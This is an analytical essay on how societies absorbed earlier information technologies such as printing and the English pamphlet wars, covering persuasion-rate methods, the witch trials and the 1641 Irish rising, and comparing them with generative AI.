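# How societies absorbed earlier information technologies, and what is different about AI

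## What it means for a society to absorb a new medium, and how that is measured

Printing spread through Europe from about 1450. Cheap pamphlets, mass newspapers, the telegraph, radio, television and social media followed, and each changed who could address large numbers of people and at what price. Scholars compare these episodes because each was an information technology shock, meaning that a new medium sharply lowered the cost of making or spreading messages, or changed who controlled them, while the public still judged what it read and heard by habits formed on older media. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, is the latest case.

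People disagree about how reassuring the history of earlier media is. Some argue that every new medium set off a panic and that societies coped. Socrates thought writing would ruin the memory, and the scholar Conrad Gessner complained in 1565 that printing presses bombarded people with information. Hardly anyone now makes either complaint about books. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* suggests this is because people mostly fear the technologies that were new in their own time.

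Their opponents make two separate arguments, often together. The first is that societies coped only after great harm. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom *AI futures* (2026) quotes, calls the European witch hunts "a catastrophe caused by the spread of toxic information", and blames printing for helping to spread the delusion. The second is that AI breaks the pattern. Harari writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that a press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it, whereas AI can. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that there may be more machine-made content than anyone can check, and that content tailored to each person may fragment people's shared sense of reality. The two arguments need different evidence because either could be true even if the other is false.

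### The cycle of technology panics

The psychologist Amy Orben makes the most careful case for the reassuring view. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. Preston concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and she likened their listening to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Orben remarks that many parents today would welcome radio plays if they drew a child away from the phone.

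Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology starts to fill children's time while adults are worried about some social problem, and the adults link the two. Politicians take up the cause, which brings headlines, and hand the search for an answer to scientists. The scientists have no theory to carry over from the previous medium, so they start again with the crudest questions (does radio cause anxiety, do comics cause delinquency) and only slowly get to better ones about which children are affected and by which content. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and adults start worrying about that instead, so the earlier panic lapses without being settled by evidence.

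Others have applied the idea to AI. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* points to "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones and wearables, and suggests that some present concerns about AI may fade in the same way. The newsletter Pessimists Archive, in *Too Much Too Much*, goes further and interprets the cycle as a series of discoveries that novels, and then radio, did no harm.

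Orben's argument does not support that stronger reading. If a panic ends because attention has shifted, its end does not show whether the technology was harmful. The fear may have been baseless, people may have adapted, or the damage may have become ordinary. Orben expects a harmful technology to appear eventually. The cases also concern children's health and conduct, and hardly cover what adults believed or how they voted. By 2025 Orben was raising a different concern. In a paper summarised by the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell argued that research on digital harms, including those from AI, now moves too slowly for governments to act on, and that companies use the lack of evidence to resist regulation. Slow research prolongs false alarms and delays action on real harms.

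### Four questions and six mechanisms

Epistemic resilience is a public's ability to keep forming mostly accurate shared beliefs, and to correct errors, when its media change. It is a more useful concept than whether a society "coped", which is too vague to assess. No single number measures resilience, but the same four questions can be asked of any period.

1. Did beliefs or votes move, and by how much?
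2. Whom did the new medium harm before anyone adapted?
3. How long did adaptation take?
4. Did the damage ever reverse?

A society can do well on one of these and badly on another. Adaptation can be very slow. Liu (2026), in *AI Virtue*, cites Michael Clanchy's history of written records in England between 1066 and 1307, in which it took centuries to develop the practices, institutions and laws that let people trust a document. Liu expects AI to become normal much faster. The effects of a medium may also be harder to reverse than people tend to assume. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that beliefs and distrust built up over years may persist after the medium changes or disappears, a property they call hysteresis. They compare this to lighting dry tinder with a match, where it is hard to tell what the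 match did once the fire has caught.

Adaptation mechanisms are the rules, institutions and habits that limit the harm a new medium does. Six of them recur from printing onwards.

Entry cost is what a sender pays to produce and deliver a message. The cost of type, paper and postage kept out some liars, but also many honest people who could not afford it. A chokepoint is a point in production or distribution, such as a press, a licence or a transmitter, where someone can stop or steer messages, and whether it protects the public depends on who controls it.

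Source reputation is the trust a named publisher earns by checking facts and loses when others catch it in an error. Audiences sometimes take it into account. *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence by the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), describes a study in which newspaper endorsements moved voters when a paper backed a candidate against its usual leaning, but had no detectable effect when the choice was predictable.

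Shared exposure means that many people see the same message, including rivals, who can answer it in public. *Filter Babel* (2026) argues that the concept of disinformation presupposes a common space where people can check claims against the same evidence, which a private chat with a machine does not provide.

Personal networks are the friends, family and local figures through whom people interpret and check what the media tell them. Contact in person is unusually persuasive, even when the visitor is a stranger. Among people who would otherwise not have voted in a 1998 election in New Haven, door-to-door canvassers persuaded roughly 16% of those they reached to vote, while mailed cards with the same content persuaded about 1%. Personal contact can spread a rumour as effectively as a correction.

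Learned scepticism is an audience's acquired habit of doubting a type of message or source, and it spreads unevenly. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that stock analysts whose firms also sold banking services to the companies they rated gave inflated "buy" advice, which large institutional investors ignored and small investors followed. People can also become too sceptical. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a learned helplessness in which people give up looking for the truth. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends scepticism calibrated to high-stakes situations and reliance on authenticated channels.

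### The persuasion rate

For the question of whether votes moved, economists have a standard measure. The persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007, is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whose behaviour it changes. Researchers take a group T with access to the medium and a comparison group C, and calculate

f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

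where y is the share of each group that does what the message urges, e is the share that receives the message, and y0 is the share that would have done it with no message at all. Since y0 is often unobservable, yC usually stands in for it, which is reasonable if few people in the comparison group received the message or if the effect is small. The formula follows from a simple picture of each group: y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0), meaning the people who needed no persuading plus the successes among those who did. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's and rearranging gives f.

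Suppose a radio station backs a party that wins 42% of the vote in towns with the signal and 40% in towns without it. Half the people in the towns with the signal listen, and nobody in the other towns can. Dividing the two-point gap by the 50% who listen gives an effect of four percentage points among listeners. Since 40% of listeners would have voted for the party anyway, the station could only win over the other 60%. Dividing 0.04 by 0.60 shows that it persuaded about 6.7% of them, a larger effect than the two-point gap suggests.

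Adjusting for how many people received a message, and how many would have acted anyway, can drastically change the estimate of its effect. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by only one percentage point, but only 10% of voters receive it and 80% would have voted regardless, so it persuades 50% of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. For decades after the 1940s, most researchers believed that mass communication had "minimal effects", mainly because surveys that followed voters through presidential campaigns found few who switched sides. DellaVigna and Gentzkow interpret later work on partisan news as showing fairly consistent persuasion rates of 10 to 20%. Wang's *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* collects rates from 3 or 4% up to 65%, and estimates a rate of about 28% for the American radio priest Father Coughlin.

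A message can have a high persuasion rate and still have little effect on a country. The mailing persuaded half of its real targets but moved turnout by only one percentage point. Judging harm requires knowing how many people the message reached and how many were open to it, as well as the rate.

The formula also has a weakness, which Jun and Lee (2018) describe in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. It divides the effect on people who listen because the signal reaches them by the share of the whole population who would not have backed the party anyway, but those listeners may be very different from the population as a whole. Suppose half a town listens whenever the station is on air and the other half never does. None of the listeners would back the party without the station, and all of them do after listening. Two fifths of the non-listeners back it regardless. The party gets 70% with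 the station and 20% without, so the formula gives 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.80, or 125%.

Jun and Lee prefer to state bounds. For the station with the two-point gap, their method puts the rate in the whole population between 3.3% and about 87%, because the figures don't show how people who never tuned in would have reacted. Even those bounds assume that nobody does the opposite of what the message urges. If some listeners do, they offset conversions in the vote totals, and the calculation gives only a lower bound, as Jun and Lee (2024) show in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*.

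Persuasion rates also depend on the method used to estimate them. Wang's table has two estimates for Fox News in the 2000 presidential election, 11.6% and 58%. Persuasion rates are a good way to tell a weak medium from a strong one, but a poor way to rank two media whose rates are a few points apart.

### What archives and experiments can show

Almost all the evidence about media before the twentieth century is archival: court records, print runs, licensing laws and letters. Archives are good evidence of whom a medium harmed and how long rules took to arrive, but weak evidence of cause. If pamphlets and violence both surged in the same decade, a war or a failed harvest may have caused both.

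A natural experiment comes closer to showing cause by using chance differences in exposure to a medium, such as those created by hills that block a radio signal. Researchers have used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in this way to study mental health. The method works only if the chance difference affects the outcome through exposure alone. It fails if, for example, Facebook chose campuses for reasons related to students' mental health. The estimate also covers only local exposure and leaves out the medium's effects on society as a whole. People in a valley without a signal still talk to neighbours who listen to the radio, and their politicians still adjust to it.

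Survey experiments assign people to messages at random. Researchers then compare answers before and after the message, or against a control group that saw nothing, as *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) explains. They often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary, so that they can compare studies that use different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves a person from the middle of the range to about the 58th percentile. Most of what is known about AI persuasion comes from these experiments, which usually record opinions and intentions. Comparing their results with a persuasion rate from a 1930s election therefore means comparing what people told a researcher with how people voted.

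Randomized experiments can also misjudge a medium's total effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook let American users announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. This produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. A trial that counted only the people it treated would have missed most of the effect. In other settings, people counteract each other, and the total effect is smaller than the individual effects suggest. Experiments that pay people to leave a platform for a few weeks can miss effects that last after people leave. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a language app, whose users will still speak the language after a week without it, even though the app helped teach them.

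### Arguing from history

Histories of a new medium mostly reflect the views of survivors and their descendants. People who look back on printing as a blessing descend from those who survived its first two centuries, and the people executed as witches in that period left no assessment of the press. The record of old warnings is skewed in a similar way. People repeat the warnings that now look silly as jokes about Socrates, while those that came true appear in books about propaganda or persecution.

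Researchers also cannot observe the same society with and without the medium. The claim that societies coped and the claim that printing caused the witch hunts therefore both lack a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Natural experiments can partly fill this gap for a county or an election, but they cannot fill it for a whole civilisation.

That leaves analogy, and Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) propose a way to make it more precise in *AI is (not) the new*. They object that someone who calls AI the new printing press could mean the scale of copying, the upset to established authorities or the speed of change, and that each meaning implies a different policy. They want a comparison to specify the site, which is the human activity a technology acts on, the logic by which the technology organises that activity, and the technical mechanism it uses. The same technology can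 have unrelated effects at different sites. The telegraph sped up news reports, and in commodity markets it gave rise to modern financial speculation. Different mechanisms can also share a logic, as when a card catalogue and a search engine both point the reader to a document somebody wrote. A language model serves the same activity, finding things out, but follows a different logic because it composes an answer itself.

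They separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on choices and institutions. The printing press's production of thousands of identical copies was structural. The break-up of the Western Church was contingent because it required vernacular translations and princes willing to protect reformers. They class the loss of provenance in language models as structural because the model blends its sources before it generates any text, and adding citations afterwards does not undo that. They concede that the line between the two categories is open to dispute, and that the opacity of these systems may partly reflect a failure to invest in understanding them.

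On this scheme, recovery from earlier shocks looks mostly contingent. The printing press made copies, but recovery depended on laws, publishers and readers' habits. These took different amounts of time and resources to develop, and nothing about the press guaranteed that they would appear.

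## Printing, the Reformation and the witch trials, 1450 to 1640

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450, and his Bible was on sale by 1455. Until then, Europeans who wanted a long text generally had to pay a scribe to copy it. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017), an early draft of a study of European printing, compares the costs of the two methods. In the 1480s a good scribe could charge one florin for copying 20 pages. The Ripoli press, which printed Plato's dialogues in 1483, spent three florins on setting 20 pages of type and then printed almost 1,000 copies. Paper and labour cost extra, but typesetting those pages came to about a three-hundredth of a florin per copy.

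Book prices kept falling long after the invention of printing. In a summary of their research for the LSE, the same two economists estimate that prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century, or 1.7% after allowing for changes in content and format. Over 100 years, those rates compound to falls of roughly 90% and 80%. Competition also lowered prices. When one more printer set up in a city, book prices there fell by 25%.

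The cost of entry fell much further for authors than for printers. A full set of printing equipment in the mid-1500s cost between 4 and 10 years of a skilled worker's wages, so few people could afford a press. But an author needed only one willing printer, and other printers would then copy the text without asking. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) describes works spreading mainly through local reprints, because books were heavy and there was no copyright. Martin Luther circulated his Ninety-five Theses of 1517 privately at first, but editions soon appeared in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel.

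By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press. Estimates of their output vary widely. Rubin cites nearly eight million books by that date, while Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, gives about 20 million volumes for the first fifty years of printing and almost 200 million for the next century.

### Eisenstein and Johns on trust in print

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that this abundance improved knowledge. Scribes added their own mistakes to those they copied, whereas printers issued many matching copies. Readers in different towns could compare these copies, and a later edition could correct the errors they found. Eisenstein wrote that "typographical fixity is a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning" (quoted in Working Library's *Typographical fixity*). Scholars could build on earlier work once they no longer had to hunt for scattered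 fragments of it.

In *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, Eisenstein was more cautious about what print did to people's minds, treating the standardization of texts and its effect on laws, languages and ways of thinking as two separate things to show. The book also covers how print repeated stereotypes and clichés along with everything else, an effect that Eudaemonist's *The Printing Revolution*, a set of reading notes, lists as amplification and reinforcement.

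Adrian Johns attacked Eisenstein's whole account in *The Nature of the Book*. As the literary scholar Peter Stallybrass summarizes it, Johns argued that printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts, that printers often sold them in small runs to narrow groups, and that people read them in very different ways. On this view, printers, booksellers and the bodies that policed them had to build trust in printed books over a long time, because the press itself gave readers no reason to believe what they read. Eisenstein and Johns debated the matter in the *American Historical Review* in 2002 without settling it. Stallybrass thinks the effects of printing were even more revolutionary than Eisenstein first proposed.

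The two positions are easier to reconcile than their dispute makes them look. Eisenstein is persuasive about how print preserved texts and let readers compare them, and Johns about why readers believed them. A reader in Basel with a local reprint of Luther could not tell from the type whether the printer had followed the original, and even a perfect copy would not have shown whether Luther was right. Deciding which texts to believe is a harder problem for epistemic resilience than preserving them, since print can preserve an error as faithfully as a discovery.

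### Presses, competition and the Reformation

The Reformation was the first mass movement to use the press. The University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?* quotes the historian A. G. Dickens, who wrote that Luther's thirty publications between 1517 and 1520 probably sold well over 300,000 copies. Dickens called Lutheranism "from the first a child of the printed book". The book historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought that thesis "ridiculous". The effect of printing is hard to isolate. The towns that took it up might have turned Protestant anyway, because they were richer, more literate or freer of outside rule.

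Rubin tested the link with data on European cities, recording which had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. Before adjustment, cities with presses were less likely to convert, apparently because large cities attracted printers and were more likely to stay Catholic. After adjusting for population, bishops, universities, trade links and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich, Rubin found that cities with a press were 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. For 1530, when the effect should have been strongest, the adjusted comparison showed no clear difference.

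Those adjustments can't account for factors nobody recorded, such as literacy before printing. Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz as a natural experiment. Early printers were mostly Gutenberg's apprentices or partners, and they kept the alloys used for casting type secret, so the craft spread outward from Mainz in rough circles. A city's distance from Mainz thus helps predict whether it had a press, and Rubin used only the differences in printing that distance predicts. With this method, Rubin estimated that a press raised the chance that a city was Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The published version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600.

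Rubin attributes the much larger second set of estimates to the fact that places full of literate churchmen attracted printers and also resisted reform, which hid the effect of the press in the simpler comparison. That is plausible, but the larger estimates depend on the assumption that distance from Mainz mattered only through printing. Rubin found that this distance did not predict a city's earlier political or religious status, or its growth, but earlier research by Dittmar did find a connection with growth in the sixteenth century. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, and the range of 11 to 29 points for 1600 is a better guide than the 52 for 1530.

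The number of printers in a city also mattered. About 40% of printing cities had a single firm, and firms that shared a city often colluded. Dittmar and Seabold compared German-speaking cities by the number of printers active just before Luther's theses. Those with two or more produced some 200 more Protestant publications between 1518 and 1554 than those with one, but had no similar lead in Catholic publications. A lone printer on good terms with the authorities had little reason to take risks, whereas competing printers needed something new to sell.

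Lively towns might have attracted both printers and religious dissenters, so Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths as chance events that increased competition. The two largest printers in Venice, for example, formed a syndicate in 1480, but both died within a year and it collapsed. Such deaths broke up cartels and let new firms enter. In German cities, each additional firm that entered because of a printer's death before the Reformation raised the chance that the city's printers would pass a given threshold of Protestant output (10, 25 or 50 publications) by 13 to 18 percentage points. Catholic output mostly rose too by this method, which weakens the claim that competition favoured Protestants in particular.

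The evidence is weakest for the last step, from pamphlets to law. In the simplest version of the analysis, doubling a city's Protestant output between 1517 and 1521 raised its chance of passing a Reformation law by roughly 19 percentage points. When Dittmar and Seabold compared cities only with others in the same small region, the figure dropped to about 12 points, a result that chance could explain. *New media and competition*, the later version of the paper, still reports a positive relationship between Protestant content and institutional change.

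These results cannot be turned into persuasion rates, because the unit is a city, and in many cities a council or a prince decided the religion, often with Church property in mind. Print also relied on personal networks from the beginning. Preachers spread the message in sermons, and literate people read the pamphlets, usually about eight pages long, aloud to those who could not read. Nearly all the variation that Rubin relies on comes from the Holy Roman Empire, the patchwork of mostly German-speaking states in central Europe, and historians doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere.

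The Reformation was a dispute about doctrine, so the spread of Protestantism does not count as a public error. Print also spread the belief in witchcraft, which was false and led courts to execute people.

### How magistrates learned to find witches

Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. Villagers had believed in harmful magic for centuries, and medieval authorities had mostly left it alone. In the fifteenth century theologians and inquisitors developed a more alarming theory, in which witches made pacts with the devil and belonged to an organised conspiracy against Christian society. The theory was older than printing, but few people outside the clergy knew it.

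Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, changed that with the *Malleus maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Evil-Doers"), printed at Speyer in 1487. Churchmen who thought his prosecutions baseless had opposed him, and he wrote the book partly to reproach them. He addressed princes and their courts as well as the clergy. The book combined the theology with instructions for investigating, interrogating and convicting a witch. Kramer told secular judges that they could use torture, hearsay and indefinite detention, which ordinary procedure restricted or forbade. Most books of the period had one edition, but the *Malleus* had 28, in one wave up to 1520 and another from 1574 to 1620.

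In 2024 a team of sociologists tested whether the trials followed the printing of the *Malleus*, using records from 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1679. About a quarter of the cities held at least one trial. The team wanted to explain why cities adopted witch-hunting, not its scale, so they tracked each city year by year and dropped it from the data after its first trial. They compared the influence of six factors: editions of the book in the previous ten years, trials elsewhere, a city's place in the trade network, religious battles, the weather and the form of local government.

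A first trial was more likely when more editions had been printed in the previous decade. The average was about 1.1 editions, and when the number rose to about 2.8 the odds of a first trial were 29.7% higher. The sociologists call the association modest because the odds in any one year were small. It appeared only after a delay, apparently because people needed time to read the book and pass on its ideas.

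The example of other cities mattered more. A city was more likely to hold a first trial if there had been trials nearby or if it had more direct trade links. Ties to other well-connected cities had by far the strongest association, and a city one standard deviation above the average on this measure had nearly 13 times the odds of starting trials. That figure may partly reflect city size, because well-connected cities were also large and the main analysis has no separate measure of population. Still, it fits the sociologists' view that a magistrate might read the theory but hesitate, since a witch hunt was costly and could go wrong, and then act after seeing a neighbouring town do it.

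The people who had to be convinced of the theory behind the trials were officials who could read, not an ignorant public. Learned people already took it for granted that Satan intervened in the world, and they drew no clear line between demonology and natural science. The *Malleus* came with a papal bull, an imperial decree and the approval of Cologne's theological faculty. It also bore the name of Jacob Sprenger, a respected Cologne professor who probably wrote none of it. Readers who judged a book by the reputation of its sources, as sensible readers do, had good reason to trust it.

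Nuremberg's council consulted the *Malleus* in 1489 while weighing charges against local people, and authorities in Trier used it to justify trials in the early 1580s. Rulers began to appoint specialist witch commissioners, whose careers depended on finding more witches. Torture made the theory of witchcraft nearly impossible to refute, because suspects confessed to whatever their interrogators expected, and each confession then counted as evidence for the next trial.

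### What the witch trial data leave open

The evidence on printing is weaker than the evidence on neighbours. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the result rests on timing alone. Anything else that made people more frightened for decades at a time, and also increased sales of the *Malleus*, could produce the same pattern. Cities near the places of publication were also no more likely to hold trials than cities farther away. Books were expensive to move, so if the *Malleus* encouraged trials, its effect should have been stronger nearby. The sociologists reply that a book loses none of its content on a long journey, and that no one knows how many copies each edition had or where they went. Both points are fair and explain why the expected pattern is missing, but they don't add evidence that the book had an effect.

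Printers may also have been responding to existing demand. Local demand alone is an unlikely explanation, because only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held trials, and three of those held none after 1489. But printers could still have been serving readers across the region. The data leave out villages and small towns, where persecution also took place.

The evidence for other explanations of the witch hunts is mixed. Some scholars argue that bad harvests made people look for a culprit, but unusual temperature and rainfall did not predict first trials in these cities. Others argue that weak states could not restrain local courts. Self-governing imperial cities had much higher odds of starting trials, but member cities of the Hanseatic League, a federation of trading towns, had odds 82% lower. A third group holds that Catholic and Protestant authorities competed for followers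 by showing zeal against witches. Direct exposure to religious fighting raised the odds of trials, but nearby battles lowered them. The sociologists do not claim to have refuted any of these accounts, and most historians think several causes worked together.

Harari's claim that printing helped to spread the delusion is therefore true in a limited sense. Printing probably brought the theory to officials who would not otherwise have encountered it. But printing did not create the theory, and people were put to death only where a court was willing to act on it.

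### Licences, the Index and reference books

Rulers first looked for a point where they could control printing, which had developed outside the guilds and with little regulation. In 1515 Pope Leo X ordered that Church officials approve books before printing, but this did not stop Luther two years later. Nuremberg's council told its printers in 1521 not to publish Lutheran tracts, then adopted the Reformation under popular pressure. The duke who ruled Leipzig held out against the Reformation until his death, but the empire was divided, so an author could go to a printer in the next territory. In England, officials had one capital city to watch, and the licensing system lasted longer, until it collapsed in the 1640s.

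The Catholic Church's most ambitious measure was the Index of Prohibited Books, a list of works that Catholics could not print or read without permission. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman version in 1559, and the Church abolished it only in 1966. Its main target was heresy, so it did little to stop a false theory that popes and theologians had endorsed. Censorship could also shield such a theory from criticism. When the priest Cornelius Loos tried to publish a book against the Trier trials in 1592, Church authorities seized it, imprisoned Loos and made him recant.

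Reputation developed more slowly and worked better for some purposes. Printers put their names on their books, so buyers could learn which shops were careful. The best early printers were scholars who edited the texts they sold. But a careful shop vouched only for the accuracy of the copy, which did not make a book like the *Malleus* any less dangerous.

The problem for scholars was that there was too much to read. The historian Ann Blair has described how they coped by using alphabetical indexes, collections of excerpts, bibliographies and systematic note-taking, many of which had medieval origins. Conrad Gessner, who complained about the flood of books, tried to list every known work in Latin, Greek and Hebrew in his *Bibliotheca universalis* of 1545. These tools were among the most durable adaptations of the period. They helped readers find and compare claims, but readers still had to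 decide which were true.

### A century and a half of harm

Printing had a powerful effect on beliefs, and whole cities changed their religion within a generation of Luther's theses. It also brought large benefits. Books in everyday languages became common, and literacy later rose in much of northern Europe. The harms fell on other people. The Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants in the Low Countries between 1523 and 1555. Most of the people executed as witches were women, and few of them could have read the book of instructions for judges on how to convict them.

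Europe adapted most slowly where the harm was worst. Nuremberg's magistrates were consulting the *Malleus* within two years of its first edition, but the great hunts at Wiesensteig, Trier, Würzburg and Bamberg took place between 1562 and 1632, some 75 to 145 years after that edition. An observer in 1520 could reasonably have concluded that Europe had absorbed the book without much damage. A few quiet decades after a medium appears therefore do not prove that it is safe.

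The delay may not apply to AI. In the sixteenth century, new ideas spread by cart or river, their supporters had to persuade one town council after another, and courts that accepted torture carried out the killing. Content now spreads in seconds, mostly to people who have no power to put anyone to death. That speed could bring harm sooner, but it also lets critics respond sooner.

Print also eventually helped discredit the witch trials. In 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee anonymously published the *Cautio Criminalis*, in which he argued that torture was producing the witches the courts claimed to discover. By then the *Malleus* had circulated for 144 years, and European courts kept trying people for witchcraft for more than a century afterwards.

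## The English pamphlet wars, 1640 to 1712

The licensing system that lasted in England until the 1640s relied on the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, which had held a royal charter since 1557. The Crown gave its members a near monopoly of printing, and in return they searched one another's shops for illegal books. The searches also protected the members' copyrights. Licensers, mostly clergymen, read texts before they went to press. Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, punished offenders. In 1637 it sentenced three Puritan writers to lose their ears and issued a decree that limited London to about twenty master printers.

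In an essay for the archive publisher Gale, the historian Jason Peacey describes officials who took notes on the offensive passages in suspect books and questioned printers about who had paid for them. But Puritans evaded these officials by printing abroad, and propaganda from the Scottish rebels still circulated in England. The government stopped printed news sheets in 1632, yet a few years later it was worrying about Thomas Cotton, an Essex man who received regular news from London and read it aloud in the streets of Colchester on market days. The sheets had covered foreign wars, and a reader who wanted English political news had to know someone who wrote letters or pay for a handwritten newsletter. Boys (2009), in *Periodical foreign news printed in London in the early seventeenth century*, argues that historians have underrated the sheets, some because they assumed censorship had made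 them harmless and others because they thought them trivial.

The system collapsed within months. Charles I had governed without Parliament for eleven years and had to recall it in 1640 to pay for a war against the Scots. The Parliament that met that November abolished Star Chamber the following July because of the court's political trials. This removed the authority behind the Stationers' searches, though nobody had set out to free the press. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 1995) describes the breakdown of a century-old partnership between the Crown and the company, which left the printers' copyrights as exposed as the government. By March 1641 the company was complaining to the House of Lords about unlicensed books.

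The London bookseller George Thomason tried to collect everything that was published, and by 1661 he had more than 22,000 items. Over 7,000 of them were newsbooks, booklets of eight or sixteen pages that Lancaster University's *Journalism during the English Civil War and the Commonwealth* describes as the earliest ancestors of today's press. The University of Oregon's *The News Revolution in England* puts the number of pamphlets in 1642 at about 2,000, or five to six a day. Thomason only began collecting in 1640, so his collection cannot show how far output had risen, but it does show how easy it had become to publish. The cheapest pamphlets were a single folded sheet, as many of Luther's had been, and a printer no longer needed a licenser's approval to sell one.

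### The Irish rising and what London read about it

On 22 October 1641 Catholic leaders in Ulster rose against the Protestant settlers to whom the Crown had given Catholic land. A linked plot to seize Dublin Castle failed. Morrissey (2024), in *1641–1642*, describes rebels driving families from their homes at knifepoint and taking their goods and land deeds. At Portadown they marched settlers onto a bridge, destroyed it and left them to drown. Elsewhere they forced people into a thatched cottage and set fire to it. Historians now put the number killed at 4,000 to 10,000. London was unprepared for the news. English officials believed Ireland was quiet, and the king's secretary of state had written that summer of "a peacable calme".

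On 1 November a group of privy councillors told the House of Commons that Irish Catholics planned to cut the throat of every Protestant in Ireland. Members heard letters from Dublin read aloud and agreed to ask the City of London for a loan of £50,000. They also ordered that leading Catholic gentlemen be watched more closely, priests expelled and foreigners checked. The anniversary of the Gunpowder Plot of 1605, when Catholics had tried to blow up Parliament, fell four days later.

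Printers then produced hundreds of small pamphlets on Ireland. Haffemayer, in *«Great Conspiracy» et «Bloody Plot»*, shows how pamphleteers made them look like reliable news by using dated letters, named correspondents and claims that a report had come by the royal post. The most widely read was probably a letter by one Thomas Partington, which described mutilation, rape and the murder of infants. According to its title page, the letter had been read in the House of Commons on 14 December, but Haffemayer found no record of that reading, or of Partington, in the Commons' journal. Some of the events it described, such as crowds being driven from bridges into rivers, resembled what had happened at Portadown.

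The same story could appear with different victims' names. A man hanged from a tree on his own land was Thomas Sevell in a pamphlet of 1641 and George Forde in an engraving of 1642. Refugees in Dublin gave sworn statements about the rising, now called the 1641 depositions, but Haffemayer could not find any of the engravings' victims in the 8,000 statements from 1641 and 1642. This suggests that pamphleteers drew on a stock of scenes, many of them familiar from older books about Protestant martyrs, and added names to make them credible. Some of the stories may still be true, because the refugees cannot have reported every death.

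Some of the writers were students. On 25 January 1642 gentlemen from Hertfordshire brought a petition to the Commons, and members learned that somebody was already selling a forged one in the county's name. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 2* records that Martin Eldred of Jesus College, Cambridge, told the House that Thomas Herbert, formerly of Trinity College, had composed the forgery in his company at the sign of the Antelope. Eldred said the stationer John Greensmith had bought it for two shillings and sixpence, about two days' wages for a London labourer. Greensmith confessed that he had printed other works by the pair, including *Good News from Ireland* and *Bloody News*, and had paid the same price for each. He also published *A discoverie of the hellish plot against divers particular of the nobility*, by E. F., about a supposed scheme to blow up Protestant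 noblemen and burn Dublin.

The House imprisoned Greensmith for about a week and Eldred for about two. Their offence was the petition, and members showed much less interest in the Irish news. As with machine-written text, somebody with no knowledge of an event could supply a plausible account of it for very little money. But the pamphlets were easier to trace. Every copy had to pass through a press and a bookseller in one city, so the Commons could find the printer and the authors once it decided to look.

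### From print to action

The fear soon spread to England. Writers reported that Catholics in Norwich meant to burn down the city, and that others had hidden 34 barrels of gunpowder under a church in Derbyshire. The title page of the Derbyshire pamphlet advertised a "bloody plot", although the story contained no bloodshed. In late December crowds gathered outside Parliament shouting "no bishops", and soldiers under Colonel Thomas Lunsford, whom the king had just put in charge of the Tower of London, attacked them. A pamphlet about a planned massacre of Londoners ended with an account of this riot and called Lunsford a bloodthirsty papist. The following August crowds in Essex and Suffolk plundered the houses of Catholics and suspected royalists.

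The largest political effect was on the king. Someone had to command an army for Ireland, and the king's opponents feared that he would turn it on them. Charles told both Houses on 14 December that he detested the rebellion, but pamphleteers printed supposed declarations in which the rebels claimed to be defending his rights. On the day the Commons jailed Greensmith, it also asked its leading member, John Pym, to write out a speech he had just made so that it could be printed. In it Pym accused the king of licensing Catholics to cross into Ireland. This provoked a long quarrel, which is documented in the records on British History Online. King and Parliament were at war by the end of the summer.

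Irish Catholics suffered most. Trinity College Dublin's *Publishing the 1641 Depositions* explains that the atrocity claims justified the Adventurers' Act of 1642 and the settlement of 1652, under which the English government confiscated Irish land for its investors and moved Irish people to Connacht in the west. Haffemayer cites the case of a captain who stopped a ship bound for Bristol in 1644 and threw sixty Irish men and women overboard. English Catholics had spent the 1630s proposing oaths of loyalty that they could take in good conscience, but Gillett (2013), in *Scorn and Scandal*, argues that the hostility after the rising frustrated their attempt to be accepted as both loyal and Catholic.

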